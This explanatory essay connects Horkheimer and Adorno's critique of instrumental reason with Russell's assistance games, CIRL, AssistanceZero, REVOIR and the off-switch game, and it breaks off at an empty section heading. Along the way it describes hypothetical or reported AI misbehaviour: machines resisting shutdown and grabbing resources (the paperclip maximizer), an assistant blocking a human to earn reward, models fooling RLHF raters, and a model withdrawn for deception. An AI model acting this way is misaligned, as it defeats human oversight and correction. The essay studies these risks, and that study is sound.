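# Assistance games and the critique of instrumental reason: does uncertainty about human preferences change how a machine reasons?

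## What is the critique of instrumental reason?

Instrumental reason is reasoning that selects efficient means to given ends without judging the ends. The critique of instrumental reason is the argument that modern societies have come to treat it as the whole of reason, and that this has seriously harmed them. The German philosophers Max Horkheimer (1895–1973) and Theodor W. Adorno (1903–1969) wrote the best-known statements of the critique. Both belonged to the Frankfurt School, a group of social theorists associated with the Institute of Social Research in Frankfurt, and both spent the Second World War in exile in the United States.

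The critique is relevant to artificial intelligence because researchers build machines that calculate probabilities and choose the best means to an end, which is almost exactly what Horkheimer thought reason had been reduced to. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed an alternative, machines that serve human preferences while remaining uncertain what those preferences are. Such a machine may reason in a new way, or it may maximize as before, with human preferences as one more unknown in the calculation. Horkheimer and Adorno never considered such machines, so any application of their critique to Russell's proposal is the work of other writers.

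### Weber's two kinds of rational action

The vocabulary goes back to the sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920). In *Economy and Society* he sorted social action into four types: action from feeling, action from habit, and two kinds of rational action.

Action is instrumentally rational (*zweckrational*) when the actor forms expectations about how things and other people will behave, and uses those expectations as means to ends he has worked out himself. The usual example is an engineer who builds a bridge because it is the most efficient way across a river. *Sociocultural Systems*, a sociology text, adds the many young people who go to university because a degree is the most efficient route to material success. Action is value-rational (*wertrational*) when the actor believes on ethical, religious or aesthetic grounds that the act is worth doing in itself, whatever its chances of success. An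 example is a pacifist who refuses the draft knowing that the refusal will not shorten the war.

Weber noticed that the line between instrumental and value rationality can blur. People may start doing a rain dance to get rain, then continue it for its own sake after they stop checking whether it works. He also thought that the more absolutely a person holds a value, the more irrational he looks by instrumental standards, because he pays less attention to consequences.

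The term "value-rational" describes the actor's conviction. It does not imply that the value is good or that the actor could defend it by argument. Horkheimer (1947) disagreed with Weber here, complaining in a note in *Eclipse of Reason* that Weber recognized no rationality by which a person could tell one end from another. He argued that if our final decisions are irrational from the start, then even Weber's richer notion of rationality only correlates one thing with another.

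### Subjective and objective reason

*Eclipse of Reason* starts from the ordinary idea of reason. Horkheimer wrote that people asked what reason is will say that reasonable things are useful, and that a reasonable man can decide what is useful to him. That answer relies on a faculty of classifying, inferring and deducing that works the same way whatever its content. Horkheimer called this faculty subjective reason. It fits procedures to purposes but does not judge the purposes, except at most to check that they serve the self-preservation of the person or the community. He reduced it to the ability to calculate probabilities and so "coordinate the right means with a given end".

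Objective reason is the older notion. Plato, Aristotle, the medieval scholastics and the German idealists held that reason exists in the world as well as in minds. They thought that everything, including human aims, belonged to an order, and that a life was reasonable to the degree that it fitted that order. They debated what the greatest good was and expected the question to have an answer. Horkheimer adds that they also accepted means-end reasoning, but only as one part of reason. Substantive reason, meaning reasoning that also judges whether ends are good, is close to his objective reason but requires fewer assumptions, because a person can argue that an aim is bad without believing that the cosmos has a purpose.

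When only subjective reason is left, calling a thing reasonable means that it is good for something else, so no aim is reasonable in itself. Two people can argue rationally over which of two aims is better only if both serve some further aim, which makes them both means. Nobody can argue rationally about the final aim. Justice, equality, happiness and tolerance are then just things people happen to want, and the claim that freedom is better than oppression has no more standing than a preference for red over blue.

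Horkheimer's political example is democracy. Suppose many people support institutions based on human rights because these are a good instrument for controlling the government and keeping the peace, and powerful economic groups then find a dictatorship more useful. On the subjective view, nobody can tell those groups that they are reasoning badly. People can only warn them that the plan might fail or endanger their own interests.

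Horkheimer took the philosopher Bertrand Russell (not Stuart Russell) as the honest case. Bertrand Russell held that ethical judgments have no property analogous to truth, but insisted that he would still see horrible things as horrible. Horkheimer admired this inconsistency. He thought a consistent Bertrand Russell would have to admit that the evil he saw was an illusion.

That last step doesn't follow. Someone who thinks that values rest on feeling can oppose cruelty wholeheartedly while denying that they reached this position by deduction. And if a theory leaves people without an argument against a dictator, that is a reason to regret the theory, but it may still be true. The democracy example does show something narrower but still serious, which is that reasoning only about means will serve whoever sets the ends, and better reasoning of the same sort offers no protection.

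### Calculation, exchange and domination

Horkheimer and Adorno (1947) gave the critique a much longer history in *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, which they began in 1942. They wanted to explain why humanity was sinking into barbarism just when its knowledge and productive power were greatest. By "enlightenment" they meant the advance of thought in general, from Homer on, in so far as it promises to free people from fear by making them masters of nature. They claim that in mastering nature, people come to be dominated themselves.

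The theoretical core is the opening essay, *The Concept of Enlightenment*. It begins with Francis Bacon, who wanted knowledge that gets things done and had little patience with knowledge that merely satisfies. Horkheimer and Adorno then trace the rise of a standard, "calculability and utility", that made thinkers suspicious of whatever did not fit it. Number became the model of what is real. They argued that when a mathematician turns the unknown into the unknown quantity of an equation, it has already become something familiar, before anyone has found its value. They were writing about nature as science treats it and did not extend the point to human wishes, but it is awkward for anyone who hopes to answer the critique by writing what people want into a formula as an unknown.

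*Eclipse of Reason* covers exchangeability less than the other themes. Horkheimer and Adorno approach it through sacrifice. The hind sacrificed in place of a daughter is a substitute, but a particular one, sacred on that occasion and not open to further exchange. The laboratory rabbit is a specimen, and any other rabbit would do. They find the same pattern in bourgeois society, which "makes dissimilar things comparable by reducing them to abstract quantities." They grant that this removes an old injustice, because people's birth does not matter in the market. The drawback is that people mould whatever abilities they were born with to the production of goods that sell.

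Horkheimer and Adorno also link instrumental reason to domination. They argue that the enlightened mind knows things the way a dictator knows people, to the extent that it can manipulate them. Their main illustration is Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. He plugs his sailors' ears with wax so that they row without hearing the song, and has himself tied to the mast so that he can hear it but not act on it. The ship gets through only because he commands other men and restrains himself. Horkheimer and Adorno read this as the pattern of all later civilization, in which people suppress so much of their own nature to survive that survival loses its point.

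The historical argument is thin. An epic poem can illustrate a pattern, but it cannot show that the pattern persisted from the Bronze Age to the assembly line, and the essay moves between Greek myth, Bacon and fascism with few of the intermediate steps. The analysis of what calculation leaves out, which is the part that matters for machines, does not depend on this history.

Horkheimer and Adorno intended the book's critique to prepare a positive concept of enlightenment, not to reject reason as such. In the preface they declare that freedom in society is inseparable from enlightened thinking, and admit that they are assuming this, not proving it. But they did not want to restore the old metaphysics as the model of substantive reason. In the opening essay they observe that the universal concepts of Plato and Aristotle reflected the inferior position of women, children and slaves in Athens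 as faithfully as they reflected the laws of physics. They are much clearer about what is missing than about what would replace it.

### Three charges

Horkheimer and Adorno's critique can be divided into three charges: that instrumental reason takes ends as given, that it puts unlike things on one scale, and that it pursues the chosen measure without limit. The division is not theirs, but it makes it easier to test a particular design against the critique. It also simplifies their argument, and they might well have disliked it, since in their preface they called false clarity another name for myth.

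The charge about given ends has the clearest support. Horkheimer argues it in *Eclipse of Reason*, and in the long discussion of the Marquis de Sade in *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, he and Adorno describe reason as "neutral with regard to ends". Sade's heroine Juliette advises anyone committing a crime to reflect on the plan for several days, consider every consequence, and weigh what might betray them as soberly as if discovery were certain. This is faultless planning, but the method provides no grounds for rejecting the crime. Horkheimer made the same point more bluntly in his wartime essay *The End of Reason*, where he wrote that when the dictators of the day appealed to reason, they meant that they had the most tanks.

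The same essay offers an economic explanation for the charge about one scale. Horkheimer argued that philosophers could come to treat the objects of the world as an unqualified mass because the economy had already levelled those objects by making money their common denominator. Reason then becomes a kind of adding machine. The complaint is that once two things have a common measure, whatever was peculiar to either drops out of the comparison, and people stop noticing that anything is gone. *The Concept of Enlightenment* describes this by saying that enlightenment "amputates the incommensurable". The two philosophers assume, with hardly any argument, that things really resist a common measure and are not just hard to price.

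The evidence for the charge about limitless pursuit is mostly historical. According to *The End of Reason*, under Protestantism people who had once worked for their salvation learned to work for work's sake, and to seek profit and power for their own sake. In the chapter on Odysseus, Horkheimer and Adorno speak of "the enthronement of the means as the end", and in the opening essay they say that control over nature has become the absolute purpose of life.

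These passages describe a society in which means have turned into ends, but they do not show that means-end reasoning must continue without limit. Weber's engineer takes his end as given and still stops when the bridge is built. Means-end reasoning has no limit only when its end is a quantity of which more is always better, such as money or power. So the charge that instrumental reason has no limit does not follow from the charge that it takes its ends as given, and either could apply to a machine without the other.

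### Why artificial intelligence invites the critique

Researchers in artificial intelligence adopted a definition of intelligence that closely fits Horkheimer's description. In the field's standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, a rational agent selects the action with the best expected result by its performance measure, given what it has observed. More loosely, a machine counts as more intelligent the better its choices are likely to serve whatever objectives it has. The definition takes those objectives as given. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew out a consequence he called the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean something like skill in finding means, so the thesis is less startling than it sounds. It is close to Horkheimer's point about subjective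 reason, but Bostrom offers it as a fact about possible minds, whereas Horkheimer was describing something that modern societies had lost.

Bostrom's best-known illustration is the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment about a very capable machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Its competence does not lead it to question whether the world has enough of them. It converts whatever matter it can reach into paperclips and paperclip factories, and it resists being switched off because it would then make fewer. All three charges apply to this machine, since its goal came from outside, it values forests and cities only for the paperclips they would yield, and no quantity is enough. They apply partly because Bostrom designed the example to show how a harmless goal goes wrong, so it is not evidence of how actual machines behave. It does show that people worried about AI safety and the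 critical theorists of the 1940s were alarmed by much the same kind of reasoner.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell warns against machines that pursue a fixed objective, and in the third part of the book he sets out a new way to think about AI. David Leslie (2019), in *Raging robots, hapless humans*, a review for *Nature*, nonetheless charged that Russell's own definition of AI reduces intelligence to instrumental rationality. Leslie found Russell's cautionary tales absurd. In one, a domestic robot cooks the family cat because a child is hungry, and Leslie could find no intelligence in that. He praised the book's emphasis on ethics and its treatment of present misuses of AI, but he argued that the real control problem is to restrain the people who build these systems under a misguided definition of intelligence.

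Leslie takes the cat example to show that such a machine would not be intelligent. Russell could reply that a machine may be capable enough to carry out the act and still miss what anybody wanted, and that reserving the word "intelligence" for something nobler does not reduce the danger. Leslie's other complaint is harder to answer. He objects to treating intelligence as an engineering problem when it calls for continuous critical self-reflection, and people in a field that measures success by objectives achieved have little occasion to reflect on those objectives. This is close to Horkheimer's charge about given ends, though the comparison rests on the similarity of the arguments, not on any claim by Leslie to be applying Horkheimer.

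### The calculation itself

The mathematics behind the definition is short. A utility is a number that stands for how good an outcome is by the agent's standard. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

Take a machine that has to cook dinner for a guest and does not know whether she likes hot food. Its designer has supplied these utilities:

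| | Guest likes hot food | Guest prefers mild food |
|---|---|---|
| Hot curry | 10 | 0 |
| Mild curry | 4 | 8 |

Before the guest arrives, the machine assigns a probability of 0.6 that she likes hot food and 0.4 that she prefers mild. These are its prior probabilities, which it holds before considering the evidence. The hot curry has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, and the mild curry has 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 8 = 5.6, so the machine starts making the hot one.

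Then the guest sits down and leaves the chilli pickle untouched. Suppose that people who like hot food ignore the pickle 30% of the time, and people who prefer mild food ignore it 90% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives a new probability that she likes hot food:

(0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.18 / 0.54 = 1/3

This is the posterior probability. The hot curry now scores about 3.3 and the mild curry about 6.7, so the machine changes the menu.

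The pickle changed the probabilities, and through them the choice, but it did not change the numbers in the table. Those came with the problem, and nothing the guest does at dinner could show the machine that pleasing her was the wrong goal. Horkheimer was describing a culture and not a formula, but his phrase about calculating probabilities and coordinating means with a given end fits this example. The example also relies on a common scale, since a burnt mouth and a dull meal had to be scored 0 and 4 before the machine could compare them. The only element missing is limitless pursuit, because the dinner ends.

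### What it would take to escape

To escape the charge that it takes ends as given, the arrangement must include some way to judge an end bad, beyond finding out whether people hold it. A machine that learns the guest dislikes chilli has learned a fact about her tastes without judging them. The judgment could come from outside the machine. Jürgen Habermas, of the Frankfurt School's second generation, looked for it in argument among people, and a machine that left ends open to such argument might escape the charge. People's wants would also have to be open to question, since Herbert Marcuse, Horkheimer's colleague in exile, held that society implants many of the needs people feel.

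A machine escapes the charge that it reduces everything to one scale only if it can leave some options unranked, or keep some considerations out of the sum altogether, without implicitly assigning them a value. A more detailed utility function does not help, because it still converts everything into a single number. A milder defence is that the number only records a ranking the person already has, and so reduces nothing. This defence depends on the assumption that people have a complete ranking to record.

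To answer the charge that it pursues its goals without limit, a machine must be able to stop when it has done enough, even if its own estimate favours carrying on. If it stops only because stopping currently scores highest, it is still maximizing and will start again when carrying on scores higher.

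## What did Stuart Russell propose, and what has been built on it?

Stuart Russell and his colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, turned his proposal for machines that are uncertain about human preferences into a mathematical model called the assistance game. Researchers have since used the model to train a building assistant, adapted it to language models, and worked out how hard it is to play well.

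### The case against the standard model

Russell uses the term "standard model" for the usual approach to AI, in which people specify an objective and the machine optimizes it. The objective might be a destination for a route planner, or a reward function, which is a rule that gives every outcome a numerical score. Russell (2022) notes in *If We Succeed* that other fields take the same approach, since control theorists minimize cost functions and economists maximize utility or welfare. He traces it to Aristotle's remark that "We deliberate not about ends, but about means." On Horkheimer's reading, Aristotle saw reasoning about means as only one part of reason. The founders of AI adopted only that part.

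Russell's objection is that people can't state what they want completely and correctly. His usual illustration is King Midas, who asks that everything he touches turn to gold, and whose food and family then turn to gold too. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) reports the general argument that nobody can put every goal, exception and caveat into a reward function and weight them all correctly. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, gives the example of a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt. Its best strategy is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up again.

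A bad objective does more damage in a more capable machine. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that if we use a machine whose operation we can't effectively interfere with, "we had better be quite sure that the purpose put into the machine" matches what we want. Russell adds that a capable machine would tend to make itself hard to interfere with. Whatever its objective, it is more likely to succeed if it has more resources and nobody interferes, so a good plan will include getting resources and preventing interference.

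Russell argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that researchers went wrong by applying a reasonable definition of human intelligence to machines. He holds that people are entitled to pursue their own objectives, while machines should pursue ours. His proposal changes whose objectives count and how confident the machine may be about them, but it keeps the idea that intelligence consists in achieving objectives. The Midas story shows the limits of this change. In Russell's telling, Midas specified his objective badly, asking for something other than what he wanted. A reader of Horkheimer might say that Midas did want gold, and that it was bad to want so much of it.

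### Three principles

In *Human Compatible*, Russell suggested three principles for the new kind of machine:

1. The machine's only objective is to realize human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine is initially uncertain what those preferences are.
3. The ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

Russell uses "preferences" very broadly, to cover how a person would rank whole futures and gambles between them. He uses "behaviour" just as broadly, to include choices, commands, requests, inaction, the things people have made, and their social institutions.

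Under the first principle, the machine's objective is to maximize reward for the person, whatever her reward function turns out to be. The principle doesn't require the machine to adopt her preferences as its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a machine that learns, by watching someone in the morning, that she wants coffee. Nobody wants the machine to want coffee itself. They describe the machine's objective as fixed, but what it requires depends on her reward function, which the machine can learn about only from evidence about people.

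Most of the safety argument depends on the second principle, and Russell concedes that uncertainty alone doesn't accomplish much. If no more evidence can arrive, the machine can average over the possibilities and behave exactly like a machine with one definite objective. The cook in the earlier dinner example averaged in this way before the guest arrived, and it would have chosen the same dish if its designer had entered the two averages as scores.

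If the machine can ask the guest first, it will cook the hot curry if she says hot (worth 10) and the mild curry if she says mild (worth 8). With the earlier prior of 0.6 for hot, the expected utility is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2. Without asking, the best it can expect is 6. The difference of 3.2 is the value of information, the expected gain from learning something before choosing, and the machine should ask as long as being asked lowers the guest's utility by less than that. It needs no separate rule about consulting people. For Russell, the main difference between the old and new models is therefore the flow of information about preferences while the machine is running.

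### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined the game formally under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. In the cooperative version, the person knows that the machine is learning from her and can act accordingly. The game has these parts:

- a set of states of the world, S
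- a set of actions for the human and another for the machine
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after the present state and the two actions
- a set Θ of possible preference parameters, one of which, θ, describes what this human wants
- a reward function R, which depends on the state, both actions and θ, and which the two players share
- a prior over starting states and values of θ, which both players know
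- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count

At the start, chance draws a state and a value of θ from the prior. The human sees θ and the machine does not. At each step both players observe the state, choose actions, and see what the other did. A policy is a rule for choosing actions given what a player has seen so far, and the aim is to find the pair of policies with the highest expected total reward:

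E[ Σ γᵗ R(state, human action, machine action; θ) ]

This is expected utility maximization again, with θ as one more unknown to average over. Neither player has a separate goal of teaching or learning. They teach or learn when doing so raises expected utility.

The basic definition assumes a single human who knows her own preferences, which never change and can always be expressed as a number. Russell says that researchers can relax some of these assumptions, and have studied games with several people and with people who don't know what they want. He lists other problems as open, including how to weigh different people's interests against each other and how to handle preferences that change. A machine might gradually mould someone's preferences into ones easier to satisfy, which he compares to the way culture and propaganda fit people to existing power structures. Marcuse made much the same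 complaint about implanted needs, although Russell arrives at it from an engineering problem.

### Solving the game

Games in which two cooperating players hold private information are extremely hard to solve in general. The running time of known methods grows as an exponential of an exponential. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that the assistance game is easier, because the human's only private information is θ.

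Their proof uses an imaginary coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. At each step the coordinator gives the machine an action and gives the human a rule, such as "make staples if you prefer staples, otherwise make paperclips". The human applies the rule to her actual preference. Everyone sees what she does, and the coordinator updates the probabilities of the different values of θ. The coordinator is now the only decision-maker, and θ is hidden from it, so the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which researchers already had methods for. The number of hidden states is just the number of world states times the number of possible preferences.

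The machine can therefore play optimally using only the current state and its posterior over θ, regardless of the history that led to them.

POMDPs are still hard to solve, and the coordinator is hypothetical. The result describes the best the pair could do if they agreed on a complete set of rules for how each would act before the human learned her own preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that nobody can program a real person to follow such rules.

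### Paperclips and staples

A two-round example in the same paper shows why the human should sometimes teach the machine. The two make paperclips and staples. The human values a paperclip at θ, a number between 0 and 1, and a staple at 1 − θ. At the start, the machine treats every value of θ as equally likely. In round one, the human makes either two staples, two paperclips, or one of each. In round two, the machine makes either 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each.

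Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she does what is best in her own round, she makes two staples, worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02. The machine infers that θ is between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25. At that average, 90 staples are worth 67.5 and 50 of each are worth 50, so it makes 90 staples. They are actually worth 90 × 0.51 = 45.9 to her.

If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02 in her own round. The machine infers that she is close to indifferent and makes 50 of each, which is worth 50 to her whatever θ is.

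| Human makes | Machine makes | Human's round | Machine's round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 1.02 | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 1.00 | 50.00 | 51.00 |

Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92 × (1 − θ) to her, and the balanced course is always worth 51. So she should make one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. Someone acting as if the machine weren't there would make one of each only at 0.5.

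The example proves that teaching can be better, but the average benefit here is small. Over all values of θ, plain play yields 69 and teaching about 69.27. If the machine could read θ directly, the total would be about 69.28, so teaching recovers nearly everything lost through the machine's ignorance.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task. A human, also simulated, steered a robot around a grid, and the robot then had to navigate alone using the reward function it had inferred. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, they compared demonstrations that headed straight for the highest reward with demonstrations chosen to be informative. The informative ones did better on every measure. They typically visited both of the good areas on the map, whereas the straightforward ones went to the best area and stayed there. An engineer who assumes that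 people act as if alone will therefore misinterpret demonstrations meant to teach the robot.

In the second round of the office example, the machine can learn nothing more. The paper proves that the machine's best policy is then to act on the average of its posterior, which makes it an ordinary maximizer with a definite objective.

### A building assistant in Minecraft

For years researchers studied assistance games only in toy settings, most of them with about ten possible preferences or fewer. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, again including Russell, studied a much larger one. A person builds a house in a version of Minecraft, a video game about placing and breaking blocks, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. The space is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, with ten block types, which allows more than 10^400 possible goals.

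The assistant maximizes the expected discounted total of a shared reward. Each block that the person or the assistant correctly places or removes adds 1, and each mistake subtracts 1. This assistant can't ask questions, but the reward gives it a reason to wait. If a block has probability p of being right by the assistant's estimate, placing it has an immediate expected reward of p − (1 − p), which is negative when p is below one half. While the assistant waits, the person keeps building and reveals more of the plan. The assistant can start early on some jobs, such as digging out a foundation, because they require little knowledge of the plan.

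Laidlaw and colleagues first tried a standard method of learning by trial and error, but most of the assistant's early blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped a little. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant can earn more reward by stopping the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

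AssistanceZero uses a neural network to predict the goal and the person's next actions, then plans from those predictions with a search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, the Go and chess program. During training, a computer model of a human builder takes the person's place. One such model, working alone, completed 70.8% of the house using 200 building actions. When it worked with AssistanceZero, the pair completed 79.8% of the house. The human model used 158 actions, and the assistant built 27% of the house.

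They then tested it with people, who each built the same house five times, once for practice and then in random order alone, with AssistanceZero, with a second AI assistant, and with an expert human helper. The second assistant had been trained to predict what builders do and then to imitate a human helper. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, participants gave AssistanceZero 3.1 on average, the second assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. Participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They particularly liked how it responded to corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would often remove the other misplaced blocks by itself.

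This is good evidence that the approach can work with real people on a sizable problem. But the experimenters chose each house and showed it to the participant as a transparent overlay on the screen. The assistant had to discover a plan the participant already had in full, and nobody had to work out what sort of house they wanted.

### A language assistant that prices its questions

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, September 2026) applied the assistance game to conversation. Its system, REVOIR, decides whether to ask a user what she meant or proceed with the task. It maximizes the expected quality of the result minus a penalty for the messages the user has to read and write.

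In REVOIR, a language model first generates several hypotheses about what the user wants and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. For each question it might ask, REVOIR simulates the user's answer under every hypothesis, revises the weights, and estimates how good its response would then be. It asks only if the value of asking, minus a penalty for asking, is higher than the value of acting now. This is the earlier dinner calculation, with numbers from a language model. If the user can correct a bad answer afterwards, REVOIR also includes the value of what it would learn from the correction. This raises the value of acting now, because a first attempt can reveal what the user wants, as a question would.

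One test, ADAPT, involved cooking tasks in a simulated household, where the user had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also scored about six percentage points higher than an assistant that always asked.

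The second test used ambiguous factual questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with a variant that rated clarifying questions by how much uncertainty they removed. With a small language model, the variant asked up to nine questions per conversation and still gave slightly worse answers than REVOIR, which asked between five and six. A question can remove a lot of uncertainty about the user without changing the best answer.

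Ordinary reasoning models did badly at judging when to ask a question. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues turned up the reasoning effort of one such model, GPT-5.4-mini, it asked for very few clarifications. They suggest that it used the extra reasoning to compose a better answer and hardly any of it to consider whether a question would help. If they are right, more reasoning of the usual kind won't by itself make a machine consult people more.

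Language models played all the users in these tests, so REVOIR's performance with real people is unknown. It also looks only one question ahead. How readily it asks questions depends on the penalty someone sets for taking up the user's time. In the cooking test, the designers set this penalty at only 0.0005 per question, on a scale where satisfying every preference scores 1. If the penalty were high enough, REVOIR would guess without asking anything.

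### Two theoretical results from July 2026

AssistanceZero and REVOIR approximate good play, but neither is guaranteed to find it. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) asked what a human and an assistant can be sure of achieving over many short rounds. In each round the human sees her current preference and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. They start with no common language, so her actions have to earn reward while the two establish what those actions mean. Even with ten possible preferences and ten actions each, there are 10^20 pairs of strategies.

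Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success by "assistance regret", the gap between what the pair earned and what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned in hindsight. Their algorithms are efficient and guarantee that, over enough rounds, the average reward reaches at least about 63% (1 − 1/e) of that benchmark. The total shortfall from that level grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds, or as the square root of T if the two players share a codebook beforehand. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. This limit applies to the worst case, so the pair may do much better in particular games.

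The assistant tries to maximize cumulative shared reward without asking the human any questions. It tries out responses and adjusts to the reward it observes after each round, which is more feedback than a real assistant can expect. The human must also follow an algorithm and change her strategy rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. The guarantee also requires that the sequence of her preferences doesn't depend on how the game goes, so it doesn't cover people whose wishes change because of what the assistant does, the case that worried Russell.

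In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) looked for games that are easy to solve. In their example, a human and a machine are building a shape, and one block already stands on top of another. The wide shape needs two more blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block adds 1 point and each wrong block subtracts 1, and the machine maximizes the expected total given its posterior.

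Suppose the human wants the wide shape, but the machine's prior for it is only 0.2. She puts a block at the side. If the machine treats this as plain building, it assumes that someone who wants the wide shape would always do this, and that someone who wants the tall shape would do it half the time. Its posterior for the wide shape is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3, so it puts its own block on top and completes the wrong shape. If she had put her block on top, the machine would have added one at the side and completed the same wrong shape. Whenever the prior for the wide shape is below one third, nothing she does can prevent this. The machine lacks corrigibility, the readiness to accept correction even when it conflicts with the machine's own estimate.

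Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this by having the machine treat the person's action as a signal. Someone who wants the tall shape loses nothing by putting her block on top, and that placement can't be misunderstood. She would therefore put it there, so if she puts it at the side, she must want the wide shape. The machine gets the right answer after one move, whatever its prior was. They prove that this works in any game where each goal has its own signal and the person loses nothing by using it.

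The proof assumes a perfectly rational human who has thought about how the machine will interpret her actions. Someone who wants the tall shape, but puts her block at the side without thinking about this, would get the wide shape from a machine that is certain it understood her. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that people can steer such a machine because it at least responds to what they do. That is an advantage over the literal-minded machine, but people first have to learn how it interprets their actions, and the paper reports no test with human participants.

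### How developers train today's assistants

Developers train the leading assistants mostly in another way, which Laidlaw and colleagues described in 2025. A model first learns to predict large amounts of text, then to imitate good answers, and finally, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to produce responses that people rate highly. Laidlaw and colleagues left training language models with assistance games to future work. A year later, REVOIR applied the idea to language models, but as a procedure that runs on top of finished models and involves no training.

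RLHF partly follows Russell's third principle, since developers treat one kind of human behaviour, ratings, as evidence of what people want. The second principle is mostly missing. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that RLHF doesn't encourage a model to stay uncertain about a user's goal, because it rewards single responses that rate well, and clarifying questions seldom do. It also rewards whatever raters approve of, so a model can gain by fooling them. In an assistance game, the reward depends on what the person actually wants, so the model gains nothing by fooling her.

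That advantage is less clear in practice than in theory. Training an assistant requires computing a reward. In Minecraft, the computer does this by comparing the blocks with a stored plan. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest writing a large collection of task descriptions and having a second language model judge whether the assistant completed each task. The assistant would then be uncertain which task it faced, but the developers would have written the tasks and chosen the judge.

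### Russell's position in October 2026

In early October 2026 OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed it to be deceptive and otherwise misaligned. "I think it's about time," Russell said in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to InternetUA's Ukrainian account of the interview, *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he said he had first used the term "alignment" for AI in 2014 and now regretted it, because people take it to mean that the only solution is a machine that knows exactly what we want and helps us get it, a goal he called unattainable. He also rejected the idea that engineers can align a system once and then leave it to run by itself.

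This is consistent with assistance games, which start from a machine that doesn't know what people want, but it fits poorly with some of the earlier work. The 2016 paper called its subject the value alignment problem and ended with the hope of machines that "provably converge to the right purpose". If no machine can ever know exactly what people want, it matters a great deal how it behaves while it is still partly wrong.

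Russell also called for government regulation, which no reward function can supply. InternetUA reports that he criticized a proposal from Anthropic's leadership to slow AI development, and called instead for mandatory government certification of models before release, as with passenger aircraft. That brings him closer to Leslie, who wanted to restrain the people who build these systems.

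## Why would an uncertain machine let people stop it, and when would it not?

People can switch off a machine that is doing the wrong thing if the machine lets them. A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to resist, since, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Russell and his colleagues used a model with a single decision to show how uncertainty about what people want can give a machine a reason to leave the switch alone. Their argument depends on several assumptions, and later writers have questioned nearly all of them.

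### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, imagine a machine that is considering a plan. The plan would be worth U to the human, and U may be positive or negative. She knows what it is worth, while the machine has only a probability distribution over U. The machine moves first and has three options:

- It can act, carrying out the plan without giving her a chance to stop it. She gets U.
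- It can switch itself off. She gets 0.
- It can propose the plan and wait. If she allows it she gets U, and if she presses the off switch she gets 0.

As in any assistance game, the machine maximizes the human's expected utility. If she allows exactly those plans that are good for her, waiting is never worse than the other two options.

To prove this, take any possible value of U. If it is positive, she lets the plan go ahead and gets U. If it is negative, she presses the switch and gets 0. Either way, waiting yields the larger of U and 0, written max(U, 0). That is at least U, which is what acting yields, and at least 0, which is what switching off yields. An option that is at least as good in every case is at least as good on average, so

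E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

If the machine thinks the plan could be either good or bad, waiting is strictly better. Its advantage over acting is the expected loss that the person prevents, which is the probability that the plan is bad times the average loss when it is bad.

The proof relies on the connection between what the person does and what the plan is worth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast the person with lightning, which can also turn a machine off but strikes good plans as often as bad ones. If the machine waits to see whether lightning strikes, its expected value is a weighted average of the plan's expected value and 0, the value of being turned off. That average can't exceed the larger of the two, so a machine that treated people as random hazards would have no reason to wait for them.

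### Booking a hotel

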